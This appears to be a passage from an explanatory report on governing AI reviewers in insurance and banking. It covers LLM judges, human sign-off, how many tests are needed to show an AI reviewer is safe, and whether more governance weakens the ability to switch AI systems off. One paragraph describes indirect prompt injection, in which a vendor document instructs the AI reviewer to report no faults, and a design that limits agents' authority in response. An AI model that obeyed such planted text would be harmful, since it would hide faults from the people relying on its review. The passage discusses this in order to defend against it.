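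The insurer can rely less on agreement between models by adding other kinds of checks. Simple code can confirm that the payment does not exceed the limit, and validators can compare suggestions with what adjusters paid on closed claims. People should also read a random sample of the claims that the judge passed, because the judge will miss mistakes that it shares with the model it checks.

### Why a person still signs

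Almost one-third of banks have partly automated testing of their generative AI models, but few let an automated test approve a model without a person, according to Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), on AI in finance, similarly argues that LLM judges should be controlled, auditable and subordinate to the validation's purpose.

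Accountability is probably one reason to limit the authority of AI reviewers. US bank regulators want challenge to come from people with enough standing to get faults fixed, and a language model has no such standing with a manager who wants to launch. Another reason is that the party under review writes much of what the AI reads. A vendor's document could contain text instructing the model to report no faults, which is known as indirect prompt injection. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's proposed design, agents therefore treat such documents only as evidence. They may propose findings and tests but cannot set the severity of a finding, approve a model or close a case.

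It would also take a long time to prove an AI reviewer safe. If it makes no serious mistake in 12 independent test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, a firm needs 299 cases without a failure. The firm in the worked example adds 100 systems a year, so it would need about three years of its own reviews to collect that many, and the AI product would have changed several times by then.

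People can sign off on work without properly reviewing it, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial suggests. If reviewers sign AI drafts as readily as developers approve an agent's requests, their signatures no longer provide a check. To guard against this, the firm can have people redo one review in ten from scratch without seeing the AI's draft, which tests both the AI and the people who sign its work. This takes 300 hours in year three.

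### Can more governance mean less control?

Most of these remedies add people, committees or suppliers to the process. Under Frimpong's "governance inversion hypothesis", such additions can reduce a firm's ability to change or stop its AI systems.

Frimpong says that formal governance structures themselves weaken control, which goes further than the older idea in organisation theory that formal structures can drift apart from real work. Besides committees without a veto and dependence on vendors, Frimpong proposes two ways this could happen. Authority fragments when compliance, legal, security and audit each own part of a decision, and layers of procedure slow the response in an emergency because nobody is sure who may act.

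Risk.net's *Model risk* reports that most of the banks in its 2026 study had set up AI governance committees but that ownership was fragmented. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that many banks have a committee but no means of stopping an AI system. At the California ethics boards, trials that needed more reviews by other offices took longer to approve.

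None of this shows that governance caused the weakness. Banks without a way to switch off their AI may never have had one, and a committee may be the first step towards getting it. Supporting the hypothesis would require evidence that firms lost control after adding formal governance, or lost more of it than similar firms that added none. Frimpong does not attempt this and calls the paper's six propositions exploratory. For evidence of how governance works in practice, the paper relies on an early mapping of AI governance roles that Frimpong co-wrote. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for AI scored higher, which supports the advice to concentrate authority but is not evidence that governance in general backfires.

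The hypothesis is most convincing for bodies that use reviewers' time without deciding anything. A new committee that met for two hours a week with all five reviewers would take up about 500 hours of their time a year and widen the year-three gap from 1,000 hours to 1,500. The hypothesis is less convincing for extra reviewers who can refuse a system.

A firm can test whether adding reviewers makes its AI systems harder to stop. Before adding a committee or an outside reviewer, the insurer could pick a system at random, ask for it to be switched off that evening, and record how long it took and how many people had to agree. It could then repeat the drill on the same system a year later and compare the results.
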